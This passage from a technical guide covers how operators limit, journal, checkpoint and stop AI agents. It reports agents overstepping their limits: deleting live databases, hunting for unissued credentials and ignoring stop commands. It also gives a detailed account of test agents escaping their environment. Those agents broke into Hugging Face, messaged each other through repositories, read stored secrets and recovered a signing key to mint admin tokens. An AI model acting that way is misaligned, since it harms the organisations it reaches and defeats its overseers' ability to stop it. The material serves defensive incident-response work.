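Test and live systems need separate credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a single token let the agent cross from it into the live system. Shared infrastructure can also expose the live system. Chandler describes how Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, used Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure that the live course platform also used. While trying to remove duplicates it had created, the agent deleted the live database. Amazon's cloud service restored it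 within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for faster support. He then added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but changed nothing about the agent. Full separation requires paying for a second system and keeping it similar enough to the live one for tests to be useful.

### Sandboxes and working copies

A sandbox can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs as well as prevent damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the example of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage. The paper also describes a tradeoff in which each tightening removes something the agent could have done, so the operator has to find the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still finish its task. A sandbox doesn't restrict what tools do outside it. An invoice agent in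 a perfect sandbox can still pay the wrong supplier if the harness gives it a payment tool.

An agent that has to change real material can start on a copy. Programmers do this with branches, separate lines of work that they merge into the main version after checks, and the same approach suits other files. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. If it had worked on a copy, the editors could have thrown the copy away.

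Railway similarly stages proposed changes to a system and applies them only when the user deploys them. In May 2026 a customer feared that Railway's own agent had erased a live database (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). According to Railway's automated reply, the customer's screenshots showed that the changes had been discarded, so they had never taken effect.

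Working on a copy protects the live records only until the changes are merged, so the protection depends on how well someone checks them first. If a reviewer approves 440 supplier records in one click, any errors in them reach the live records. The copy can also go out of date before the merge, and if staff edit the same records overnight, someone has to reconcile the two versions in the morning.

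### Caps on speed and value

A rate cap limits how many actions the harness or the receiving system will accept in a given time. It is very effective against runaway speed. If the file system had required a person's approval after 100 deletions, the 48,000-file deletion would have stopped in a fraction of a second. The drawback is an extra request whenever someone does want to delete thousands of files.

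Rate caps are weak protection when an agent goes wrong at its normal pace, as the invoice agent did. A cap of 150 invoices an hour would never have taken effect. Slowing the agent to 60 an hour would have halved the suspect invoices to 130, but the run would have taken 20 hours, too long to finish overnight.

A value cap limits the total at stake between two checks. If the company allows $150,000 of payments before a person must check them, and invoices average $1,000, the agent pauses after every 150 invoices. The first pause comes before the fault, and the second comes at 22:30, after 120 suspect invoices instead of 260. That helps only if the person checking notices the wrong details. The whole job would need seven checks, and the agent would have to wait whenever nobody was available to do one.

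*Bounded Agents* (2026) puts this into a formula. Every resource *r* gets a damage score, *blast(r)*, between 0 and 1. An agent may act on a resource within its permissions only if

*blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed*

where *β_max* is the agent's damage budget and *β_consumed* is what it has already spent. The system charges the budget before each action runs, so an agent can't overspend and settle up later. The paper proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it, provided that each delegation keeps or narrows the permissions and the budget. Splitting a job among helpers therefore doesn't enlarge the blast radius. The proof takes the scores as given, however. PocketOS would probably have scored a token for managing domains as almost harmless.

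### Starting with a few cases

Site reliability engineers release new software to a small group of users first, called a canary, and watch for trouble before they continue. They also divide some services into cells, self-contained copies that each serve a fixed group of customers, so that a fault in one cell doesn't spread. The six agencies similarly recommend expanding an agent's access and independence in phases and reducing them after failures.

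A canary matters because restoring the old version of an agent doesn't undo what the new version did. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested automatically written changes to an agent's instructions on 50 simulated airline tasks. Restoring the saved instructions brought back the original behaviour. But while the changes were in use, they altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation (uncertainty range 8% to 27%), some for the better and some for the worse. A similar effect from a change to the invoice agent would alter about 204 outcomes across 1,200 invoices, but only about ten in a canary of 60.

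Rare faults often don't appear in small groups. An error that affects 1% of invoices has a better than even chance of not appearing in 60 of them. A canary at the start of the night also wouldn't have caught the corrupted supplier list, because the agent only began using it at invoice 181.

Cells can limit the damage from a fault that arises midway through a task. Suppose four separate runs each handle 300 suppliers at 30 an hour, each from its own list. If one list becomes corrupted, the same exposure window contains 65 suspect invoices. If all four runs read one shared list and it becomes corrupted, the company still has 260 suspect invoices and has to stop four runs. The protection therefore depends on maintaining separate lists, which takes extra work.

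### Holding an action until someone could have noticed

Delayed release reduces the harm per action by keeping each action cancellable for longer. It does not slow the agent or speed up detection. The bank released payments hourly, which gave the invoice company too little time to cancel 180 of its suspect payments.

With a three-hour hold on each payment, the first suspect payment could not go out before 00:30. All 260 would still be in the queue when the agent stopped, and the company would have 50 minutes to cancel the earliest. But every supplier would be paid three hours later, which few would notice overnight.

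A hold must last longer than detection and stopping combined, with enough time left to cancel the held actions. If it is too short, the number of actions that go through is roughly the action rate × (exposure window − hold). If the alert had taken five hours instead of two, the exposure window would have been 5 hours 10 minutes, and 260 payments would have gone through despite the three-hour hold. The company should therefore base the hold on the slowest detection it considers plausible, so payments that nobody checks overnight have to be held until morning.

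A hold also has to cover every route to the action. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but a command sent through Railway's programming interface took effect at once. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong live volume by the same route (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*), and a staff member replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer's message describes the deletion as a personal mistake, so the gap was dangerous whether or not an agent was involved.

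After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. When a customer accidentally deleted a volume on 5 May (shawn-gay (2026), in *Postgres DB Recovery*), Railway's automated reply pointed to a restoration link that worked for 48 hours. Such a delay protects a customer only if the agent can't shorten it or empty the queue of pending deletions itself.

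The rule applies to backups too, because a backup is useful only if it is kept until someone discovers the fault. Railway's *Backups* lists schedules that keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 days and monthly copies for 89 days. If corruption goes unnoticed for ten days, every clean daily copy will have expired, and the owner will have to restore an older weekly or monthly one.

Some work can't be delayed. A customer who asks a support agent to unlock an account won't accept a three-hour wait, and an agent can't continue if its next step needs the result of an action still in the queue. Related actions need the same hold. If the company delays the payments but lets the emails go out, 260 suppliers will read that their money is on its way while the company is cancelling the payments.

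## Recording enough to recover from

Delaying the 260 payments helps only if the company can tell which ones to cancel and what each supplier's record contained before the agent changed it. That information is easy to save when the change is made but may be impossible to find later. Every change goes through the harness, so it can keep a journal, an ordered record with an entry for each action. Before each action, the harness records what it is about to do and why, a copy of the prior state, an idempotency key and the approval it relied on. Afterwards, it adds the external system's reply.

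The harness should record the intended action by copying the exact tool call. The entry should also include the model's stated reason, but that may not be the real cause of the action, so the harness should note which inputs the agent used as well. If every entry includes the version of the supplier list, one search finds all 260 suspect invoices.

A prior-state copy is a copy of what a record or file held just before a change. It makes restoration possible and helps with diagnosis. If the old records were correct, the company could compare old and new account numbers to narrow the 260 suspect payments to the 39 wrong ones, plus any to suppliers that had really changed banks.

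What the agent wrote is also worth saving. If a record no longer matches it, somebody has edited the record since, and restoring the old copy would erase their work. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that Hermes, a general-purpose agent, stores a fingerprint of each file it writes, and that its rollback normally skips any file that has changed since.

An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and carry it out only once. Some actions don't need one. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for agents that work on shared data at the same time, distinguishes writes that set a value from writes that build on the existing one. Setting a supplier's account number twice is harmless, but queuing a payment twice creates two payments. The harness has to store the payment's key before sending the first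 request, because the bank would treat a retry with a new key as a new payment. If the key is derived from the invoice number, it also protects against a second run paying the same invoice. These protections work only if the bank supports idempotency keys.

The record of an approval should include who gave it, when, and what that person saw. Without those details, the company can't tell whether the agent exceeded its permission or somebody approved a mistake.

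The reply to a tool call often contains the only reference number the company can use to trace or cancel the action. A recorded reply can also keep the agent from repeating the action. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a system that logs every irreversible tool call. When a restored agent requests a payment again, a language model compares the new request with the logged one, ignoring details such as timestamps. If they match, the system returns the recorded reply without contacting the bank. If the amount or recipient differs, it blocks the call.

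### Writing the entry before acting

If the harness acts first and writes the entry afterwards, a crash in between leaves a change with no record. Databases avoid this through write-ahead logging, which Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES* (1992), describe in detail:

1. The database creates a log record with a sequence number. The record contains what is needed to undo the change and to redo it, either as the values before and after or as an operation such as "add 5".
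2. The database copies the record to storage that survives a crash.
3. Only then may it overwrite the stored data.
4. When the transaction ends, the database adds a commit record. The transaction counts as complete once that record and all its earlier ones are in safe storage.
5. After a crash, the database reads the log, redoes any changes missing from the stored data, and then undoes the changes of transactions that never committed.

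ARIES also logs each undo step, so that a crash during recovery doesn't make the database undo its own repairs. People cleaning up after an agent should likewise record in the journal any refunds or cancellations they make.

An agent's journal follows the same order but gives a weaker guarantee. A database can finish or reverse everything itself because it controls both the log and the data, but the invoice company doesn't control the bank. When a journal entry has no reply, like the one for the payment of invoice 440, the company at least knows which payment to ask the bank about.

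Most of the agent's calls to outside systems also take effect at once, like small committed transactions. Gray, McJones and colleagues note in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (1981) that only a new, compensating transaction can undo a committed one, so the journal has to record whatever that compensating transaction will need. The entry below is for invoice 412, one of the 12 wrong payments still in the queue at 23:40.

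| | Supplier record | Payment | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | Change account from …4471 to …9902 | Queue $1,140 to account …9902 | Tell the supplier that $1,140 is on its way |
| Reason and inputs | New details in supplier list, version 8 | Invoice 412 is due | Payment queued |
| Prior state | Full old record, with account …4471 | No earlier payment for invoice 412 | Nothing to restore |
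| Idempotency key | Not needed | invoice-412-payment | Mail system doesn't accept one |
| Approval | Finance manager, 19:45, whole run | Same | Same |
| Reply, added afterwards | Saved at 23:25:40 | Accepted, reference 88213, release at 00:00 | Accepted for delivery at 23:25:55 |

With this entry, someone who knows nothing about the run can cancel payment 88213 and restore the old account number. They can also see that the supplier was sent an email promising a payment that will now be late.

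If the harness can't write the entry, it shouldn't make the call. Hermes instead carries on with an edit when its snapshot fails. That is convenient for the user, but an edit classed as restorable may then have no saved copy.

### Tools that save what their reversal needs

For some actions, making the prior-state copy takes real work. The command DROP DATABASE deletes a whole database, including everything needed to rebuild it. CoAgent therefore requires every tool that changes something to have three parts, unless no reversal is possible:

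- **Prepare** runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the reversal will need. For DROP DATABASE, that is a copy of the database's structure and all its rows.
- **Execute** carries out the action.
- **Reverse** is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state from the saved material.

Whoever builds a tool has to work out how to reverse its actions before any agent uses it, and so finds out early if they can't be reversed. CoAgent labels a tool unrecoverable if it sends external mail or makes payments. It puts the agents in a fixed order at the start and holds any call to an unrecoverable tool until all the agents earlier in the order have finished.

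Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks that involved diagnosing and repairing a server cluster. A second agent, which could read the cluster but not change it, wrote tools for the first agent as it needed them. It wrote 12 tools that changed something, and each had a reverse script that ran. This is encouraging, but the reversals are meant to resolve interference between agents during a session, and the test measured task completion rather than recovery from a bad run.

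CoAgent also deletes the saved copies when the session commits, on the assumption that nobody will want to undo anything after that. This is too early for recovering from misbehaviour. If nobody had stopped the invoice run, it would have finished at 06:00, and the copies would have been gone by the time a supplier complained at 09:00.

### Three scopes of checkpoint

A checkpoint saves a whole body of state at once instead of recording each action, as a journal does. This is more practical when an agent has run hundreds of commands with effects that nobody listed. *Safe to Resume?* sorts 12 checkpoint systems by whether they mainly restore the framework's own state, the files in the workspace, or the whole machine.

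| Scope | System | When it saves | Default limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph | After every step of the workflow | None on history |
| Framework state | CrewAI | After each completed task | Optional cap on the number kept |
| Workspace files | Cline | After file changes and terminal commands | None on history |
| Workspace files | Hermes | Before file edits and commands it recognises as destructive, if the user has switched checkpoints on | 20 per project, 500 MB in total, no file over 10 MB |
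| Whole machine | E2B | When the developer's code requests it | None; kept until deleted |

Framework checkpoints are small because they save only the agent's memory and plan. If an agent on LangGraph deletes a folder, going back to an earlier checkpoint restores the agent's memory of the folder but not the folder itself.

Cline and Hermes, by contrast, save the workspace in a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. This leaves out the memory of running programs, installed system software and any files elsewhere on the machine. The limits can also exclude files a user would expect to find, such as a 12 MB supplier spreadsheet in Hermes. Hermes also skips folders with more than 50,000 files, deletes the checkpoints of projects it hasn't touched for a week, and takes no checkpoints when the agent's commands run in a container. If the agent changes files on every turn, 20 checkpoints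 cover only the last 20 turns.

Other products set different limits on what they save. IBM's *Rollback*, the documentation for a coding agent called Bob, lists databases, logs, media files and files of secrets among the things Bob's snapshots exclude. Deleting an old conversation also deletes its snapshots. An operator should therefore check that the checkpoint includes the files at risk, not just that checkpoints are turned on.

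E2B, a cloud sandbox service, briefly pauses the sandbox and saves both its disk and its memory, including running programs. This is the most complete of the three scopes, but E2B saves only on request, so anything that happened since the last request is missing. Planarian, built by Guo and colleagues, also saves all the processes and files inside one container together. None of these systems restores a supplier record or a payment held elsewhere.

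### What wider checkpoints cost

Saving more state takes longer, so it helps to know when saving less is enough. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) took sets of 100 tasks that an agent could already solve, crashed each run once at a random point, and tested whether the restored run still ended correctly. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation worked for 8% to 13% of tasks. Restoring the files as well raised this to only 28% to 42%, because many tasks also relied on running programs, which this did not restore. On SWE-bench, where the agent repairs faults in software, restoring the conversation and files worked every time.

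Restoring the running programs as well always worked, but saving everything after each turn made some tasks take 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared one server. Crab reduces this slowdown by watching the operating system for lasting changes and saving only what changed. Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no checkpoint. Crab missed no change that mattered in a test on 2,063 hand-labelled turns.

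Crab saves a checkpoint while the agent waits for the model. If the model's reply arrives first, Crab holds it back until the checkpoint is complete, so the agent can't act before its recovery point is saved. This applies the write-ahead rule to a whole sandbox. In tests with a crash in every task, Crab recovered all the tasks and took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes or checkpoints. But the tests replayed recorded runs whose plans were sound. They show that Crab can return to the latest checkpoint, but that is often the wrong checkpoint to restore after an agent misbehaves.

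*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes each checkpoint faster by saving only what changed since the previous one. In its coding tasks, an average step changed about 12% of the agent process's memory and 0.005% of the file data. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model, and a restore took 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same workload, E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

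DeltaBox's restore speed matters less for recovery than it did in the test. The agents there were trying out alternative solutions and went back to an earlier state about 28 times per task, whereas someone restoring a stopped agent does it once and won't notice half a second. The more useful finding for recovery is that it is practical to checkpoint every step. However, DeltaBox covers only the agent's processes and the files of its task, and when disk space is short it deletes checkpoints that the agent's search can no longer reach, even though an investigator might want them.

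### Durable execution

Some operators run their agents on a workflow engine, a program that carries out a job as a series of steps and stores the result of each completed step in a database. After a crash, the engine reuses the stored results and continues from the first unfinished step. Engineers call this durable execution. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* explains that, for an agent, the engine has to store every model reply and tool result, since the model might respond differently if asked again.

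DBOS, which sells such an engine, also recommends it for investigating an agent's bad behaviour. A developer can copy a run up to the step before the mistake, change something and continue from there, without paying for the earlier steps again. The copy should use test systems, because it will actually make the remaining tool calls.

*Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, by Restate, another vendor, argues that saved checkpoints aren't enough. The library that saves them stops when the agent's process stops, so something else has to detect the failure and restart the run. A durable execution engine does this automatically. That is useful after a crash but dangerous when an operator stops the agent on purpose, because the engine may restart the run if the operator kills the process without cancelling the workflow.

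Durable execution still requires idempotency keys. If the bank accepts a payment and the process stops before the engine has stored the reply, the engine has no record that the payment went through, so it repeats the step.

### Where to keep the records

An agent that can change its own records can destroy the means of recovery along with the data. The harness should write the journal with a credential that the agent never holds, to a store that allows new entries but not changes or deletions. Hermes keeps its checkpoints in the user's home directory, so an agent that runs commands as that user could probably delete them. DeltaBox keeps its checkpoint files on the sandbox's disk, so they would be lost with the sandbox. Crab is safer because it runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox.

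The records also have to be separate from the data they protect, unlike the PocketOS backups, which shared a credential with the database. Mohan and colleagues describe keeping two identical copies of the log on different devices, which guards against a broken disk. Gray and colleagues give the more general requirement that redundant copies should fail independently.

Separate copies can still fail if people neglect them. Installations of System R, an experimental IBM database, had about 25 years of combined service when Gray and colleagues wrote about it. Nearly all its unrecoverable losses came from operator errors, such as failing to make the backup copies, or from bugs in the software that copied and restored disks. Someone therefore has to check regularly that the copies exist and can be read.

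### Storage and privacy

The journal takes up little space. At 5 KB for each of three actions per invoice, the overnight run would produce 18 MB, or less than 7 GB in a year of nightly runs. Full copies of a machine are far bigger. Saving 1 GB of memory after each invoice would take 1.2 TB a night. Writing that much data also slows other work, and Wu and colleagues found that 64 simultaneous saves of 1 GB took 47 seconds even on fast disks.

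Privacy is the more awkward problem, because a thorough recovery record can contain secrets that a thief could use. Crabbox, a tool for running code on rented cloud machines, warns its users that a full-disk checkpoint can capture passwords and access keys. Users can't delete checkpoints stored by Cloudflare, one of Crabbox's providers. These expire 30 days after their creation or last use, so Crabbox advises replacing any secrets they might contain. IBM avoids part of this problem by leaving files of secrets out of Bob's snapshots, but if the agent overwrites such a file, the snapshot can't restore it.

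The journal holds old and new bank details for up to 1,200 suppliers, so the company should encrypt it and limit who can read it. It should still keep the journal for months, since a supplier may take that long to report a missing payment and there may be no other record of which details the agent replaced. It should delete copies of the agent's machine much sooner, perhaps after a few days. It may not need these copies at all, because the supplier records, payments and emails it would have to repair are all on other systems.

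## Deciding to stop, and stopping everything the agent started

A good journal helps the invoice company only after somebody decides to end the run, and in the example that decision took two hours. An operator can shorten that delay by agreeing in advance on what counts as a reason to stop and who may stop the run without anyone else's approval.

### Reasons to stop

A single event can justify a stop if it almost never happens in a sound run, such as an agent using a credential nobody gave it or trying to switch off its own logging. Software can watch for these events and halt the run without waiting for a person. The agent at PocketOS searched unrelated files for an access token before it deleted anything, so such monitoring might have stopped it in time.

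Other faults show up only as a higher error rate, and somebody has to examine the work to find them. If a share *p* of the invoices is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one wrong invoice is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

Of the 260 invoices the agent processed from the corrupted list, 39 (15%) were wrong. Checking 20 of the 260 at random would have had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85^20) of finding at least one error.

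The checks should sample recent work. By 22:30 the agent had processed 300 invoices, of which about 18 were wrong. Checking 20 invoices from across all 300 would have had a 71% chance of finding an error, because the sample would have included sound invoices from early in the evening. Checking 20 from the last hour alone would have had a 96% chance. If those checks had taken 20 minutes and the company had then stopped the agent and held the 23:00 release, it would have had 160 suspect invoices instead of 260, and 60 suspect payments would have left the bank instead of 180.

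Sampling often misses rare faults. If 1% of invoices are wrong, checking 20 gives an 18% chance of finding at least one error, and a 95% chance requires checking 299. The checker also needs a source other than the corrupted list, such as the bank details printed on the invoice, or every payment will look correct.

One wrong invoice doesn't prove the agent is faulty. Suppose 0.5% of invoices contain a mistake even when the agent is working properly. A sample of 20 will then contain at least one mistake about 10% of the time, so hourly samples over a ten-hour run would raise nearly one false alarm a night. If the company waits for two errors in the same sample, false alarms fall to about one in 220 samples, but the chance of catching the corrupted list falls from 96% to 82%. A reasonable compromise is to pause the agent after one error, check 20 more invoices, and stop it if they contain another.

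### False alarms and delay

How sure the person on duty needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose that pausing a sound agent for an hour costs $200 in staff time. Leaving a faulty one running for an hour sends another 18 payments, worth $18,000, towards wrong accounts. If *q* is the probability that the agent is really faulty, pausing is the cheaper choice when

*q × 18,000 > (1 − q) × 200*

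This is true whenever *q* is above 1.1%. Even if the company could later recover half the money, the threshold would rise only to about 2.2%. A person who thinks an alarm has a 5% chance of being right should therefore pause the agent before investigating.

The formula's result changes when stopping is itself harmful, as it would be for an agent that assigns ambulances. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, advises operators to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to. The formula also doesn't account for people learning to dismiss alarms when false ones are frequent.

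The person on duty should be able to pause the agent without asking anyone. If they had to wake the finance director at 23:30 and it took half an hour, the agent would process another 60 invoices and the bank would make its midnight release. John Strand, who owns a security firm, says in Security Magazine that organisations should define who may decide to shut down network access and protect the people who make that decision. Protection matters because everyone can see who ordered a needless stop, whereas the damage from waiting is rarely attributed to one person.

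### OpenAI's response in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes in unusual detail how long OpenAI took to stop them. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags network scanning. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that they needn't stop it |
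| 5 July | After an internal service fails, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises a new alert |
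| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and blocks new runs of the test |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work using that family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The stop on 19 July came 22 days after the first of these alerts and eight days after the break-in began. On 27 June the responders already knew that agents were leaving messages for one another and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but they didn't decide to stop them. Scanning a network may have looked like normal behaviour in a hacking test, which is a good reason to write down beforehand what agents are not allowed to do in such a test. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise the significance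 of the messages between agents.

The 5 hours 34 minutes between the last alert and the first stops also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets, take control of a host machine and create an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. One agent completed its assigned hacking task three minutes before the stops began.

On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and it warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them so the old ones no longer worked. It had therefore begun to contain the damage before OpenAI knew its own agents had caused it. The matching credentials helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident.

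OpenAI now expects its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

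These are goals, and OpenAI has not yet published how often it meets them. It estimates from a later review of its logs that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The limits would be too slow for some other work, since two consecutive 30-minute periods would let the invoice agent process another 120 invoices.

### Pausing, finishing the step or killing

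Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself do damage. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposes that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown, either of the whole agent or of one kind of action, such as anything that uses financial credentials. The shutdown needs to be graceful because if someone halts a scheduling agent after it has invited two of five people, those two will expect a meeting that nobody else knows about.

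There are three ways to stop an agent, and they leave different things unfinished.

| Method | What happens | When it is right | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness makes no new tool calls but keeps the agent's memory and processes | The alarm may be false, and the harness still controls the agent | Background commands and timers that keep running |
| Drain | The agent finishes its current piece of work and starts no more | Half a piece of work is worse than a whole one, and the work is probably sound | Possibly one more wrong result |
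| Kill | The operator ends the agent's processes at once | A command already running is doing harm, or the agent is getting around its controls | Half-finished steps and unknown outcomes |

Draining suits a planned stop. If the bank is about to close its service for maintenance, the invoice agent should finish its current invoice, which takes at most 30 seconds. Draining would be wrong at 23:40, because the agent would finish the invoice from the corrupted list and send one more email that nobody can retract.

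Killing the agent at 23:40 left the outcome of the payment for invoice 440 unknown. The harness could instead have refused new calls at once and waited another minute for replies to calls it had already sent. It would then probably have received the bank's reply accepting or rejecting the payment. For most office work, it makes sense to pause this way first and kill the processes once someone has confirmed the fault.

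However, a pause may not be enough when a command is already running. If the agent has started a script that deletes files, the script will keep running while the harness waits, and a deletion as fast as the 48,000-file one leaves no time to investigate. The control also has to work outside the conversation with the model. The Meta director who sent stop commands to her email assistant was relying on the agent to obey, and it kept deleting emails.

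### The stopping procedure

A pause takes one command, but it reaches only what the harness is about to do next. The rest of the procedure deals with everything the agent has already set in motion:

1. Hold outgoing releases.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
3. End its processes.
4. Find its sub-agents and scheduled jobs.
5. Block late writes.
6. Preserve the evidence.
7. Confirm from outside the agent that it has gone quiet.

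**Holding releases** comes first because queued actions take effect without the agent. Article 12 of RTS 6, the European Union's technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm, already requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The rule covers orders because an order waiting at an exchange can still trade after the program that sent it has ended. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it would have to cancel every order to cancel the faulty algorithm's orders. The kill function doesn't reverse completed trades.

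The invoice company needs both of these abilities too. It should be able to ask the bank to suspend everything in the queue before midnight, and each payment should carry the number of the run that made it. Suspending the whole queue is quicker than cancelling payments one by one because staff don't first have to work out which of the 80 are wrong. The company can't do this if the bank doesn't offer the service or has nobody to answer at night. A hold can also delay payments unrelated to the agent, such as salaries, and anything in a queue that staff forget to hold, such as outgoing emails, will still go out.

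**Revoking credentials** cuts off processes nobody has found yet. The company should first make sure its staff use a different credential to manage the payment queue, or it will lock them out along with the agent. A running agent can also respond to revocation by looking for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did when one didn't work, so the company should pause the harness before revoking any credentials.

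Organisations are often slow to revoke a credential because they don't know what else depends on it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, found that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026). Saul's remedy is to list all of a system's roles, keys, service accounts and delegated tokens before anything goes wrong.

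A revoked token may also keep working until it expires, because some systems check only its signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it. Replacing one credential achieves little if the agent holds others, a problem that Security Magazine notes for human intruders in its summary of a joint government advisory. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Agents had also left behind material from which a later run recovered a signing key, the secret that a system uses to issue valid tokens. The later run used the key to make itself a new administrator token. In such a case, the operator has to replace the signing key as well as the tokens.

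The same advisory warns responders not to act too early, since an intruder who notices may change tactics. That is a poor reason to delay stopping a faulty agent. The invoice agent won't change tactics if it notices responders, and it affects two more invoices every minute they wait.

**Ending the main process** can leave programs it started still running. Many servers, like durable execution engines, also restart a program that dies unexpectedly. The operator should therefore cancel the job in whatever system launched it, then shut down the sandbox or machine from outside. If the agent has gained control of the machine, these steps aren't enough. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the cluster, the group of machines they belonged to.

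**Sub-agents and scheduled jobs** may be running elsewhere under other names. The search should cover timers, rules that start a job when a message arrives, and approval requests still waiting in an inbox. A request from the stopped run may still go through if a manager approves it the next morning. The journal shows which calls created something, and each outside platform can usually list what a given account has created since 20:00.

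This search can miss anything with little traffic, such as the version OpenAI found on 29 July, six days after staff had reported everything shut down. Agents can also leave instructions for other agents. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories, which are storage areas for software, because agents had used them to exchange messages.

**Blocking late writes** is necessary because an old request can arrive after everything else has stopped. Suppose the agent sent an update to the supplier database at 23:39, and a network fault delayed it until 23:52. By then staff may have corrected the record, and the late update would overwrite their correction. A fencing token prevents this. It is a number that goes up every time control of a resource passes to somebody new:

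1. The company gives the invoice run the number 57, and the harness attaches it to every write.
2. The database remembers the highest number it has received.
3. When staff take over, they raise the number in the database to 58 and use 58 for their own writes.
4. The delayed request arrives with the number 57, and the database rejects it because 57 is lower than 58.

An idempotency key wouldn't help here, because the delayed request isn't a repeat of anything the database has carried out. The delayed request will still get through if it arrives after staff choose the number 58 but before they send it to the database.

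Fencing protects only systems that check the number. A bank probably won't check it, so the company would have to send the agent's payments through its own gateway that does. The gateway can't recall a payment it has already passed on, and an agent with the database password and a shell could bypass it.

**Preserving evidence** conflicts with stopping quickly, because ending a process erases its memory. If the pause is holding, the operator can save a snapshot of the whole machine before ending anything. This took E2B about a second in the tests described earlier. Logs are less urgent, but someone should copy them before automatic clean-up deletes the sandbox. On 5 July OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage when it took the service offline. The Nextgov commentary *3 priorities for federal CISOs in the agentic era* (2026) argues that the evidence should include the agent's chain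 of instructions. Without it, investigators could see that the agent paid the wrong account but not whether its task, its supplier list or a planted message led it to do so.

Incomplete evidence limits what the company can later tell suppliers. SANS, a security training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only report that it had found no sign of tampering. A company that restores and deletes things before copying them can usually only report that it found no sign.

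**Confirming that everything has stopped** means checking the systems the agent could reach, because a "stopped" status in the harness covers only the harness itself. The invoice company should check the bank's list of payments, the mail server's log and the database's audit log for new activity from the run's accounts. Monitoring has to last longer than the longest delay the agent could have set up. If a failed email is retried after four hours, ten minutes without activity prove little. Even long monitoring can miss a weekly job, or one that uses an account nobody has associated with the agent.

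### Ten practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA

Other companies besides OpenAI lost control of agents that summer. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. In October, NIST published voluntary guidance with CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guidance uses the US government's current term for AI, "super intelligence", but covers agents that exist today.

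NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence<br>6. Limit the harm and stop what the agents are doing |
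| Recover | 7. Check that containment works, and reinforce it, before agents start again |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Make information about the incident public |

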